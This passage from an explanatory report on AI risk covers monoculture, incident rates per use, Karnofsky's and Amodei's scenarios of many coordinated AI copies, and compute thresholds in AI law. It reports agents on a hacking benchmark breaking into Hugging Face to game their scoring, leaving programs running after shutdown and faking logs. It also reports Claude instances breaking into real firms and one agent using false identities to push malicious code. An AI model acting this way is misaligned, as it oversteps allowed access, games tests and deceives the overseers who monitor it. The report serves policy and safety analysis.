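*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that these comparisons depend heavily on how much agreement we should expect from independent models. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would agree more often than random guessers. Careful human recruiters working separately would also all reject some of the same weak applications. In both experiments, the agreement above chance therefore overstates the effect of the models' similarity.

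Raghavan has since questioned some common objections to monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan observe that if there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people end up without work whether or not employers share an algorithm. Even when employers use different algorithms, a candidate ranked second by all of them can miss out because each employer prefers someone else. They consider the loss of independent information a better objection, because combining many different judgements can be more accurate than relying on one. A single system that combined several algorithms could recover that advantage, though they doubt that building it would be practical.

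The argument about exclusion works because the number of jobs is fixed. It doesn't carry over to security flaws or dangerous advice, where there is no such limit on how many people one fault can harm.

### What wide use makes easier

Wide use also exposes faults. A fault that occurs once in a million uses should appear within about a minute and a half in a service with a billion uses a day, but it could stay hidden for years in one with a thousand. OpenAI's simulations depend on wide use, since they reuse more than a million real conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes cases where the company's filters let through content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was.

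The benefit of discovery depends on how quickly the developer notices a problem and responds to it. If the popular service takes a week to notice and fix its one-in-a-million fault, the fault will cause about 7,000 cases first.

More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with its October 2025 update, and psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses. The cost of this work does not grow with the number of users, so a company with 800 million users can pay for it more easily than one with 8,000.

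Sharing a model becomes an advantage once the developer has a fix, because one update can reach everyone who uses the service. After an OpenAI update, responses that fell short of the company's standards became 65% to 80% less common across several kinds of mental health conversation. Such updates do not reach copies of open-weight models that people run themselves. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that discrimination in hiring may also be easier to find and remove when one algorithm determines the outcome than when many interact.

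Wide use also multiplies benefits. If the average use does more good than harm, more use increases both the number of people harmed and the net benefit, so counting only the harms would make the most useful system look like the worst.

### Incidents per use

Dividing incidents by exposure compares systems more fairly than counting total incidents. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that the number of reported incidents depends on the true rate of harm, the amount of use, and how likely people are to notice and report a problem. The recorded rise in AI-assisted hacking attacks in 2026 could come from an increase in any of the three.

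Incident counts also depend on how an incident is defined. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD's monitor sometimes records a broad news story alongside separate events. Their counts are therefore not interchangeable.

Harm relative to use is easiest to measure for self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them to report both collisions and miles driven. Press-based data are poor even for these cars. Abraham and colleagues found 75 incidents in the AI Incident Database between July 2014 and February 2025, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. Deepfake use has no comparable direct measure, so they estimated it from the number of programmers who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake tools. They concluded that current incident data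 can't give exact risks, and recommended that experts use the data to judge whether a type of harm is rare, spreading or under control.

Estimating the rate of a severe harm reliably takes a great deal of exposure. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show a difference in serious crashes between driving systems.

Trout and colleagues tried to estimate the rate of incidents relative to use for frontier AI as a whole. They combined incident reports, lawsuits and companies' records of misuse into an incident index, and spending, user numbers and tokens into a usage index. Use rose substantially faster than incidents, even when they left out one or two of the data sources. But they had only three yearly data points, and the incident index mixed actual harms with attempts that companies had blocked.

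More people can be harmed even when the incident rate really does fall. If use rises tenfold and incidents triple, for example, the rate falls by 70%. Incidents may also become more severe. Trout and colleagues contrast a chatbot that invented an airline's refund policy in 2022 with the wrongful-death lawsuits of 2025.

The choice of denominator can even reverse the trend, as in this invented example:

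| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 200 million |
| Messages | 10 billion | 100 billion |
| Incidents | 100 | 400 |
| Incidents per million users | 1 | 2 |
| Incidents per billion messages | 10 | 4 |

Each message became safer, but people sent five times as many, so the risk to each user doubled. An engineer comparing two versions of a model needs the rate per message, or per task if the model works as an agent. A parent deciding whether a child should use the service needs the rate per user. Hospitals and police forces need the total number of cases because they have to deal with every one.

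## Whether many copies acting together are more dangerous

Multiplying a failure rate by the number of uses works when each instance fails independently, but not when instances share what they learn and pursue one aim, because a group may be able to do things that none of its members could do alone. This worry was purely theoretical in 2022, but a large incident at OpenAI and several smaller ones elsewhere have since provided some evidence for it.

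### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the argument in a 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Other writers had focused on systems far more intelligent than any human. Karnofsky argued that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them:

1. Training a human-level AI takes far more compute than running one copy of it.
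2. Its developer could therefore use the same amount of compute to run several hundred million copies for a year.
3. Those copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. Their number could reach billions.
4. If they worked together against humanity, they could match it in numbers and resources, and might win without any single copy being superhuman.

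In his essay, Karnofsky assumed that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity and considered whether they would succeed. He left aside why they would attack.

The figure in the second step comes from one division. Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10^30 FLOP and that each copy would need 10^14 FLOP per second:

10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP per second = 10^16 seconds ≈ 317 million years

The compute used to train the model could run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. If the copies worked at human speed without breaks, they would do as much work as about 1.3 billion full-time employees.

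Both inputs came from the "biological anchors" report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which used the human brain as a guide to how much compute a human-level AI would need. Cotra's central estimate for running one was about 10^15 FLOP per second, and Karnofsky used a tenth of that. With Cotra's figure, the same training compute would run only 32 million copies. But Karnofsky also chose a fairly low figure for training compute, to fit a scenario in which human-level AI arrives around 2036. Cotra's central estimates for both would have given more copies.

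No known training run comes close to 10^30 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra's used about a thousandth of that, enough to run about 300,000 copies for a year at the compute per copy that Karnofsky assumed. But OpenAI's chips together may already have enough arithmetic capacity for tens of millions of instances of the example model. Large populations of copies may therefore have become possible before any training run of 10^30 FLOP, though current models aren't yet human-level in Karnofsky's sense, because they can't do everything a remote worker can.

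Karnofsky also answered some objections. People could switch off the servers, but the copies might find hardware out of people's reach, for example by persuading human allies to rent it. Different companies' AI systems might keep one another in check, but not if they all sided with each other. Both answers depend heavily on the AI systems coordinating. The essay says little about how they would do this, beyond a footnote suggesting that they could open email accounts and write to each other.

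### A country of geniuses

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes a similar population, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of instances of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He expects clusters large enough to run them by about 2027. The instances could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do. Amodei asks readers to imagine how a national security adviser would assess the threat if 50 million such geniuses appeared somewhere in the world.

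Each of these copies would be superhuman on its own, so the comparison isolates the effect of numbers less well than Karnofsky's does. Amodei is also less willing to assume that the copies would share a goal. Models pick up many humanlike characters from their training text, and Amodei thinks people who predict inevitable takeover are wrong to treat every model as pursuing one narrow aim.

But the copies could also get a common goal from their owner. One of Amodei's scenarios is a country of obedient mercenaries controlled by a dictator or a rogue company. If one person gives all the orders, 50 million copies work toward the same goal. This makes Karnofsky's assumption easier to satisfy than it first appears, because a coordinated population could be dangerous even if every model did exactly what its owner asked.

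### Whether copies would cooperate

There are reasons to expect copies of one model to cooperate even if they don't share an owner. They have the same weights, so each should be good at predicting how the others will act, and developers train models to work in teams. If training has given one copy a harmful tendency, the others probably have it too.

Copies with the same weights may still have different tasks, however, as when one negotiates for a buyer and another for the seller. People are also much alike, and they still have trouble trusting each other's promises. A copy may also be unable to tell whether a message comes from another copy or from an imitator.

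A worldwide population would also have many owners. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Rivalry between governments could divide AI systems further, with American and Chinese models working against each other. This rivalry could also make the danger worse, though Karnofsky's scenario largely leaves it out. Governments that feared attack might build fortified data centres with their own power supplies and give AI systems military work, which would make each part of the divided population harder to shut down.

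### Whether copies would be cheap

Reasoning models raise doubts about the assumption that a human-level copy would be cheap to run. At its most expensive setting, OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per task. If the first human-level system cost as much, 300 million copies that each completed one task a day would cost $900 billion a day. Running them for a year would cost more than three times the world's economic output in 2021.

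One reply is that running many copies in parallel is itself a form of inference scaling, so the large amount of compute used for one answer could instead run many copies that each use less. This restores the number of copies, but the argument may still fail because those copies might no longer be at human level.

A better reply is that prices are falling. At the 13-fold yearly drop that Emberson and Roodman measured, a $3,000 task would cost about $230 after one year and $18 after two. The same 300 million tasks a day would then cost about $1.9 trillion a year, or roughly 2% of the world's 2021 output. If prices for human-level work fall as fast as prices on benchmarks have, expensive reasoning would delay Karnofsky's population by a few years but not rule it out.

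### Whether the work divides

A larger workforce only helps if its members can do useful work at the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard models of economic growth ignore this limit by assuming that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. In Trammell's model, the rate of progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the research effort available or the technology for dividing and coordinating it. If current methods allow only 10,000 agents to work usefully on a project, another million agents add nothing until the methods improve.

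Some work has to happen in order. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory, which could not double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers worked on it, because they would have to build and test each improvement before starting the next. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, shows how much this can limit the speedup from adding workers. If a share s of a job must happen in sequence and n workers split the rest perfectly, they finish it 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n) times as fast as one worker. With s at 5%, 100 workers are about 17 times as fast as one, and a million are only about 20 times as fast.

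Copies may also duplicate each other's work. Two identical research papers are worth no more than one, and copies of the same model tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together.

Trammell also gives the main reply, which is that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new instances can start with the same weights and context and can share code and experiment logs without years of education. Replacing human researchers with AI could therefore bring a large one-off increase in how many researchers can work together. Developers might eventually also make AI teams more varied than human ones. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but says that researchers have barely studied how far the work can be divided.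 One proposed experiment would give larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

Limits on dividing work among agents matter most for long research projects. A search of thousands of computers for one with a weak password can be split almost perfectly, since each agent can check different machines and only one needs to succeed. Harder attacks fall between these two cases, because agents have to build on each other's discoveries.

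### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was an attack of this kind. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the way the task requires. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in an internal service they all used.

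On 8 July one agent began leaving messages on the message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues to how OpenAI scored the test. There were tens of thousands of agents, which means at least 20,000, so at most about 6% of them used the board.

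The agents organised themselves quickly. One became a central coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. Agents claimed ownership of projects and gave each other time to veto risky steps. After a case of mistaken identity, some began signing their messages cryptographically. Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, sometimes leaving programs running to report to the board after the agents themselves had shut down. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

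Discoveries also spread fast. On 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% after one agent found a way to read some of Hugging Face's files and another posted a working copy of the method. The agents' written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks. At least one agent refused to take part.

This is strong evidence that agents can coordinate without being told to, though they did not share the kind of goal Karnofsky imagined. Many faced the same problem, an impossible task, and they worked together to get around it. About 95% were instances of an unreleased research model and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, so cooperation did not require identical weights. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, which may explain some of the behaviour.

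The group also wasted a great deal of effort. Agents overwrote each other's work, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a high-stakes plan. The main project was itself unnecessary. Within hours, agents knew how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, and submitting it would have earned full marks. But they had concluded from the benchmark's paper that OpenAI would check how they got their answers. OpenAI ran no such check, so hundreds of agents spent days on a problem that did not exist. This is the kind of shared error Trammell warns about, and adding more copies did not correct it.

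Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. This gives some support to the objection that people can switch off the servers while agents run on their developer's computers. However, OpenAI reported that agents compromised more of its own infrastructure over the following week.

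METR's account has limits. Three investigators, including Cotra, spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and METR warns that it may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. METR also couldn't determine how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

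### Incidents with a single instance

Anthropic searched its own records after the break-in became public. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported six runs in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, out of 141,006 reviewed. Anthropic later found a seventh run and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which revealed no other case of similar severity. The seven runs make up four incidents:

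| Model | Runs | Instances working together | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | None | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | None | Attacked the same real company in all four runs |
| Internal research model | 1 | None | Broke into a company, then stopped on recognising that it was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | None | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

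Each run used a single instance, which worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours. One instance was enough to do real damage, as when Mythos 5 used credentials from one of the 15 systems to get into a security company's database.

The four Opus 4.7 runs are the most useful comparison with Hugging Face. They all attacked the same real company because they were the same model doing the same test, and the test's fictional target shared that company's name. The runs repeated the harm, but none could build on what another had found.

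The difference between the companies' incidents does not prove that Claude models are less inclined to cooperate, because the tests were different and OpenAI's agents had found a place to leave messages. In a separate case, Mythos 5 did look for partners. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a cyber challenge that the institute ran 122 times with internet access. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly through one agent's sustained effort.

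That agent created several false identities to pressure a software project's maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. It also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used what it had left. A public website was enough to connect them, so counting the instances running at once would not have revealed the link. The false identities had the opposite effect, making one instance look like several people.

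### Copies that can reach one another

Communication between agents can matter more than the number of agents. Suppose a break-in requires three discoveries, and each agent has a 1 in 500 chance of making any given one. An isolated agent has to make all three itself, but if agents share what they find, a different agent can make each discovery.

| Agents | Discoveries | Chance that the break-in succeeds |
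|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its own only | 1 in 125 million |
| 30,000 | Not shared | About 1 in 4,000 |
| 700 | Shared | 43% |

The 700 agents that communicate are far more likely to succeed than 30,000 that don't. The calculation assumes that agents' chances are independent, which exaggerates the advantage because copies of one model tend to miss the same things. If the model can't make one of the discoveries, no number of copies will help. But the gap in the table is so large that communication would still matter most under much less favourable assumptions.

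The total number of agents matters before a group forms, because one agent must first find a way to communicate. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% with 100 agents and 95% with 30,000. After that, what the agents can do depends largely on how many connect and share a task.

In the earlier comparison of two imaginary systems, the phone app typically ran 20,000 instances and the laboratory's model ran 300. The app's instances answer separate people's questions and normally cannot see one another. The laboratory's instances run long experiments and probably share files, so they are more likely to act together even though there are far fewer of them. Their number could also grow if one of them became able to rent more computers, a possibility Karnofsky raised even for a world with few copies.

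To estimate the risk from many copies acting together, a developer needs to know which copies can leave information where others will find it, how long they run, and whether they have similar tasks. The developer's own records may not be enough. For example, OpenAI believed its agents were isolated, but they communicated through a service it had provided for installing software.

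## Training-compute thresholds in law

The European Union and three American states use training compute to decide which AI developers must assess their models for large-scale dangers and report to a regulator. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP and the states' is 10^26. In 2026 the tenfold difference became a political dispute in Washington, a few months after California's law failed to cover the Hugging Face break-in.

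### What the laws require

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider, the company that puts it on the market, must notify the European Commission. According to Heim and Koessler, the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attackers.

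A provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite its training compute, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also impose the same duties on a model below the threshold if it finds the model comparably capable.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets its threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Developers of models above the threshold must publish a transparency report on each new frontier model and tell the state about "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish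 a safety framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws with the same 10^26 threshold. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) counts all three states' laws as enacted.

| Law | Compute line | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
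| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, rebuttable | Duties have applied since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | 10^26 operations | Enacted |
| Illinois | 10^26 operations | Enacted |

The example model, trained with 1.2×10^25 FLOP, would exceed the EU's threshold but has about an eighth of the compute needed to exceed the states' threshold.

The states took their threshold of 10^26 operations from federal policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the federal government at that level, and a Biden export rule of January 2025 used the same threshold. The Trump administration withdrew both in 2025, so no federal compute threshold is in force. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would restore the 10^26 threshold and place heavier duties on developers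 that earn and spend more.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend training-compute thresholds mainly on practical grounds. They accept that direct tests of a model's capabilities would be a better guide to its risks, but note that developers can give regulators a compute estimate before there is a model to test.

Outsiders can also check the figure without learning how the model works. Suppose a cloud company rents a developer 10,000 H100s for a week. Even at full speed, those chips could perform only 6×10^24 FLOP in that time, so the cloud company knows the run can't have crossed the EU's threshold. A run lasting a month could cross it. This check works less well for developers that own their chips, since no separate company holds the records.

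Evading a compute threshold is difficult because, for a given design and training method, a developer that uses less compute gets a weaker model. Heim and Koessler recognise that better methods reduce the compute a given capability requires, but they don't regard this as evasion because it happens gradually and across the whole industry. Distillation fits their argument less well, because the European Commission doesn't require developers to count the teacher model's training compute in the student's total.

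The last practical argument for training-compute thresholds is that, because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts developers who could not afford the paperwork. At the H100 prices and utilisation used for the example model, a run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, costs roughly $10 million to $21 million, and a run of 10^26 costs ten times that. This protection weakens as compute gets cheaper. If the price keeps falling by a factor of 1.5 a year, a run at the EU's threshold will cost about $3 million to $6 million in three years.

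Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should use training compute to decide which models to examine more closely. Compute thresholds should give regulators early notice of powerful models and ensure that companies put appropriate resources into studying the risks. Regulators could also require precautions above a threshold, provided that developers can drop them if tests show they are unnecessary. Heim and Koessler think most AI rules should not depend on compute.

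In 2024 they recommended counting only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to a model's compute, and 14% in the largest typical case they knew of. That advice is now less sound because reinforcement learning has become a much larger part of training. California's rule counts reinforcement learning, so it now gives a more accurate total.

But no counting rule fully solves this problem. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2×10^25 FLOP, then uses 1% more compute on improvements equivalent to a tenfold increase. The official total rises to 2.02×10^25 FLOP, which is below California's threshold, but the model performs as if it had been trained with 2×10^26 FLOP, which is above it.

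### Hooker's case against thresholds

Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, published the best-known critique, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, in 2024. She argues that how compute relates to risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, so a fixed threshold will soon no longer cover the right models. She also argues that people who rely on thresholds overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

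Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant problems but misdescribes what the rules do. The EU's law and the 2023 executive order used compute mostly to trigger notification, testing and security measures, and made further precautions depend on the test results. A threshold used this way can work without predicting when a model will learn to write malware, as long as most of the models that might have learned to do so are above it.

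This answers the second objection better than the first. If dangerous models can be trained with less compute each year, a fixed threshold misses more of them, whatever happens to the models it catches. Heim and Koessler propose updating the threshold, and LawAI, a legal research institute, calls updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. Yet the states adopted the same number as the 2023 executive order. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a threshold covering the same capabilities two years later would have been about 1.3×10^25.

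Whether an update should raise or lower the threshold is also less obvious than this calculation suggests. Heim and Koessler give reasons to raise it, for example if experience shows that models just above it are harmless, or if cheaper compute brings in small companies that can't afford to comply. A government might therefore need to lower the threshold to keep up with algorithmic progress and raise it to keep the number of regulated firms manageable, which it can't do with a single number.

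The European Commission can change its threshold without rewriting the AI Act, but changing California's would take another law. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, with the first report due in 2027 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but it can only make recommendations.

Governor Gavin Newsom made an argument similar to Hooker's when he vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024. He wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill that also has a compute threshold. The two decisions are easier to reconcile if a threshold only selects models for scrutiny, because the false sense of security Newsom described comes from assuming that every model below the threshold is safe.

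### How much error a filter can tolerate

A compute threshold can be useful even if most of the models it covers are harmless, provided that examining them costs little compared with the harm prevented. Suppose that examining a model costs $5 million, and that examining a dangerous one prevents $1 billion in expected harm. Lowering the threshold is then worthwhile if more than one in 200 of the newly covered models is dangerous. The policy would break even at exactly one in 200, with the other 199 examinations finding nothing.

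The best threshold depends on the duties it triggers. If crossing it costs a company $100 million in audits, security and delay, at least one in ten of the newly covered models would have to be dangerous to justify lowering the threshold. A low threshold therefore makes more sense for a duty to notify than for a long list of obligations. People who disagree about whether to set the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP often disagree more about the cost of those obligations, or the size of the harm, than about how well compute predicts risk.

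No such calculation would justify using compute as a measure of danger. A model trained with 10^27 FLOP isn't a hundred times as dangerous as one trained with 10^25. A regulator who set fines or safety standards in proportion to compute would have no evidence for that proportion.

### What the lines catch and miss

The table applies both thresholds to models of different ages that have usable compute estimates. The last column gives each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

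| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1×10^25 | Yes | No | 126.2 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | 3.8×10^25 | Yes | No | 129.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3×10^24 | No | No | 133.1 |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 1.2×10^26 to 5.7×10^26 | Yes | Yes | 137.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B (2026) | Probably under 2×10^24 | No | No | 145.0 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5×10^26 | Yes | Yes | 146.9 |

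The EU's training-compute threshold ranks GPT-4 and Qwen 3.6 in the wrong order of capability. GPT-4 is above the threshold and Qwen is below it, but Qwen scored nearly 19 points higher with less than a tenth of the compute.

Whether the filter failed by missing Qwen 3.6 depends on what makes a model dangerous. When Alibaba released it in April 2026, Grok 4, which scored slightly higher, had been out for nine months. If defenders had used those months to prepare for models of that strength, a regulator lost little by not examining Qwen 3.6. But if the danger comes from what a model can do regardless of its rivals, such as giving instructions for making a weapon, a model that matches last year's best can do as much harm as they could, and far more people can afford to run it.

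Compute thresholds can miss models that are risky for reasons unrelated to capability, such as weak safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment observed in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's compute threshold. Tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Training compute doesn't measure the strength of safeguards, so a lower threshold would help only by bringing such models to testers' attention.

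Specialised biology models, even Evo 2 at about 2.2×10^24 FLOP, also fall below both thresholds. The 2023 executive order addressed this with a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which Evo 2 would have exceeded by a factor of more than 20. The states copied the order's general threshold but not the biological one.

Both thresholds cover GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network. The states' threshold may have missed some of Astra's strongest competitors, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it. The EU's threshold probably covers most of those models, though some doubt remains because Anthropic said many of them used much less compute than the states' threshold.

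### How many models will cross

A training-compute threshold that covers a handful of models today could cover hundreds in a few years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses Epoch AI's data to forecast how many models will exceed such thresholds. In April 2025, Epoch AI estimated that about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP and two were above 10^26.

| Line | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% interval |
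|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Under the median projections, the number of models above the EU's 10^25 threshold would rise more than fivefold, and the number above the states' 10^26 threshold would rise about fortyfold. Nearly half of the models above the EU's threshold would then also be above the states' threshold, so the two laws would cover much more similar groups of models than in 2025.

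Kumar and Manning first projected that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90% of the training compute.

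The forecast is very sensitive to the share of compute that goes to the largest training run. Suppose developers use 10^28 FLOP for training in one year, and 90% of it goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest. If the largest run uses a tenth of the total, or 10^27 FLOP, that 90% is enough for roughly 30 models of middling size for that range. If the largest run uses half, or 5×10^27 FLOP, the 90% is enough for only about six. Past shares varied widely, so Kumar and Manning simulated shares from 5% to 50% when they tested their method on earlier years. For the forecast itself, they adjusted the range because they expected more companies to train models at the largest scales.

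Kumar and Manning's figures don't translate directly into numbers of regulated models. Epoch AI's list includes only notable models, which makes the count too low, and companies that modify other developers' models might add to the number regulated. But the EU's rules don't cover models available only in China, and may not cover image and video generators. The pattern from 2017 to 2023 may also have changed. If other developers follow Anthropic in getting frontier results from smaller training runs, fewer models will cross 10^26 than Kumar and Manning expected.

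They also tested a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. In the median forecast, it would add a steady 14 to 16 models a year, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. With GPT-6 Astra as the largest run, the threshold would now be about 9.4×10^25, close to the states' number. That stability in the yearly count would help a regulator with a fixed staff. But the threshold would stop covering a model once a rival trained one more than ten times larger, even though the smaller model had become no safer.

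### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect. On 10 August, two California Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told them that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

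Snow did not specify which threshold. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, listed the candidates as the compute line, a spending test, and a harm test of 50 people killed or injured or $1 billion in damage. The law's definition of a critical safety incident settles most of the matter. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gaining access to a frontier model's weights, changing them or stealing them, with death or injury as a result
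- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The break-in caused no known deaths or injuries, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so the first three don't apply. The law lists autonomous cyberattacks among the dangers, but an attack becomes a reportable harm only at that scale.

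The fourth is less clear. Mission Local (2026) reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving a monitor. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a second reason the law didn't apply, which is that it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the statute's exclusion covers only deception during a test designed to elicit it, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. A lawyer could therefore argue that the break-in was reportable, but would also have to show that it revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A spokesperson for the emergency office, however, told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company.

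The compute threshold probably had little to do with why the law didn't cover the incident. Outside estimates put GPT-4.5 above 10^26 FLOP, so OpenAI almost certainly counts as a frontier developer. At least on the state's reading, the law's definition of harm excluded the incident regardless of the models' training compute, so lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP would have made no difference. OpenAI has not published training compute for either of the models behind the agents. If both were below the threshold, that would be a second reason the law didn't cover the incident.

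Legislators had chosen this definition deliberately. One amendment to SB 53, listed in an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. The vetoed SB 1047 had also covered events that increased the risk of a catastrophe without causing one. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told Mission Local that it would have covered the break-in. That seems likely, since a swarm of agents attacking another company is good evidence of increased risk.

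California has another source of information about models that developers use internally. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. These summaries could describe the weaknesses that led to the break-in, but they are confidential and contain the developer's own judgement of the risk. When Bauer-Kahan asked whether the state had received any reports through its new portal, Snow said officials were working with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not mention a report.

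A few months later, policy researchers led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment reviewed California's SB 53 in *Trust but Verify* (2026). They cite cases in which models exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and they expect such incidents to become more frequent. They call SB 53 a critical first step and recommend that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They treat the choice of which companies to cover as a separate design decision, which fits the break-in, where the law identified the right developer but did not require it to report anything.

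OpenAI itself has asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Bauer-Kahan thought the state had probably learned more from the companies' voluntary disclosures than it would have through the law. Voluntary disclosure is a weak basis for oversight because the state learns only about incidents that a company chooses to reveal.

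### The dispute over 10^25

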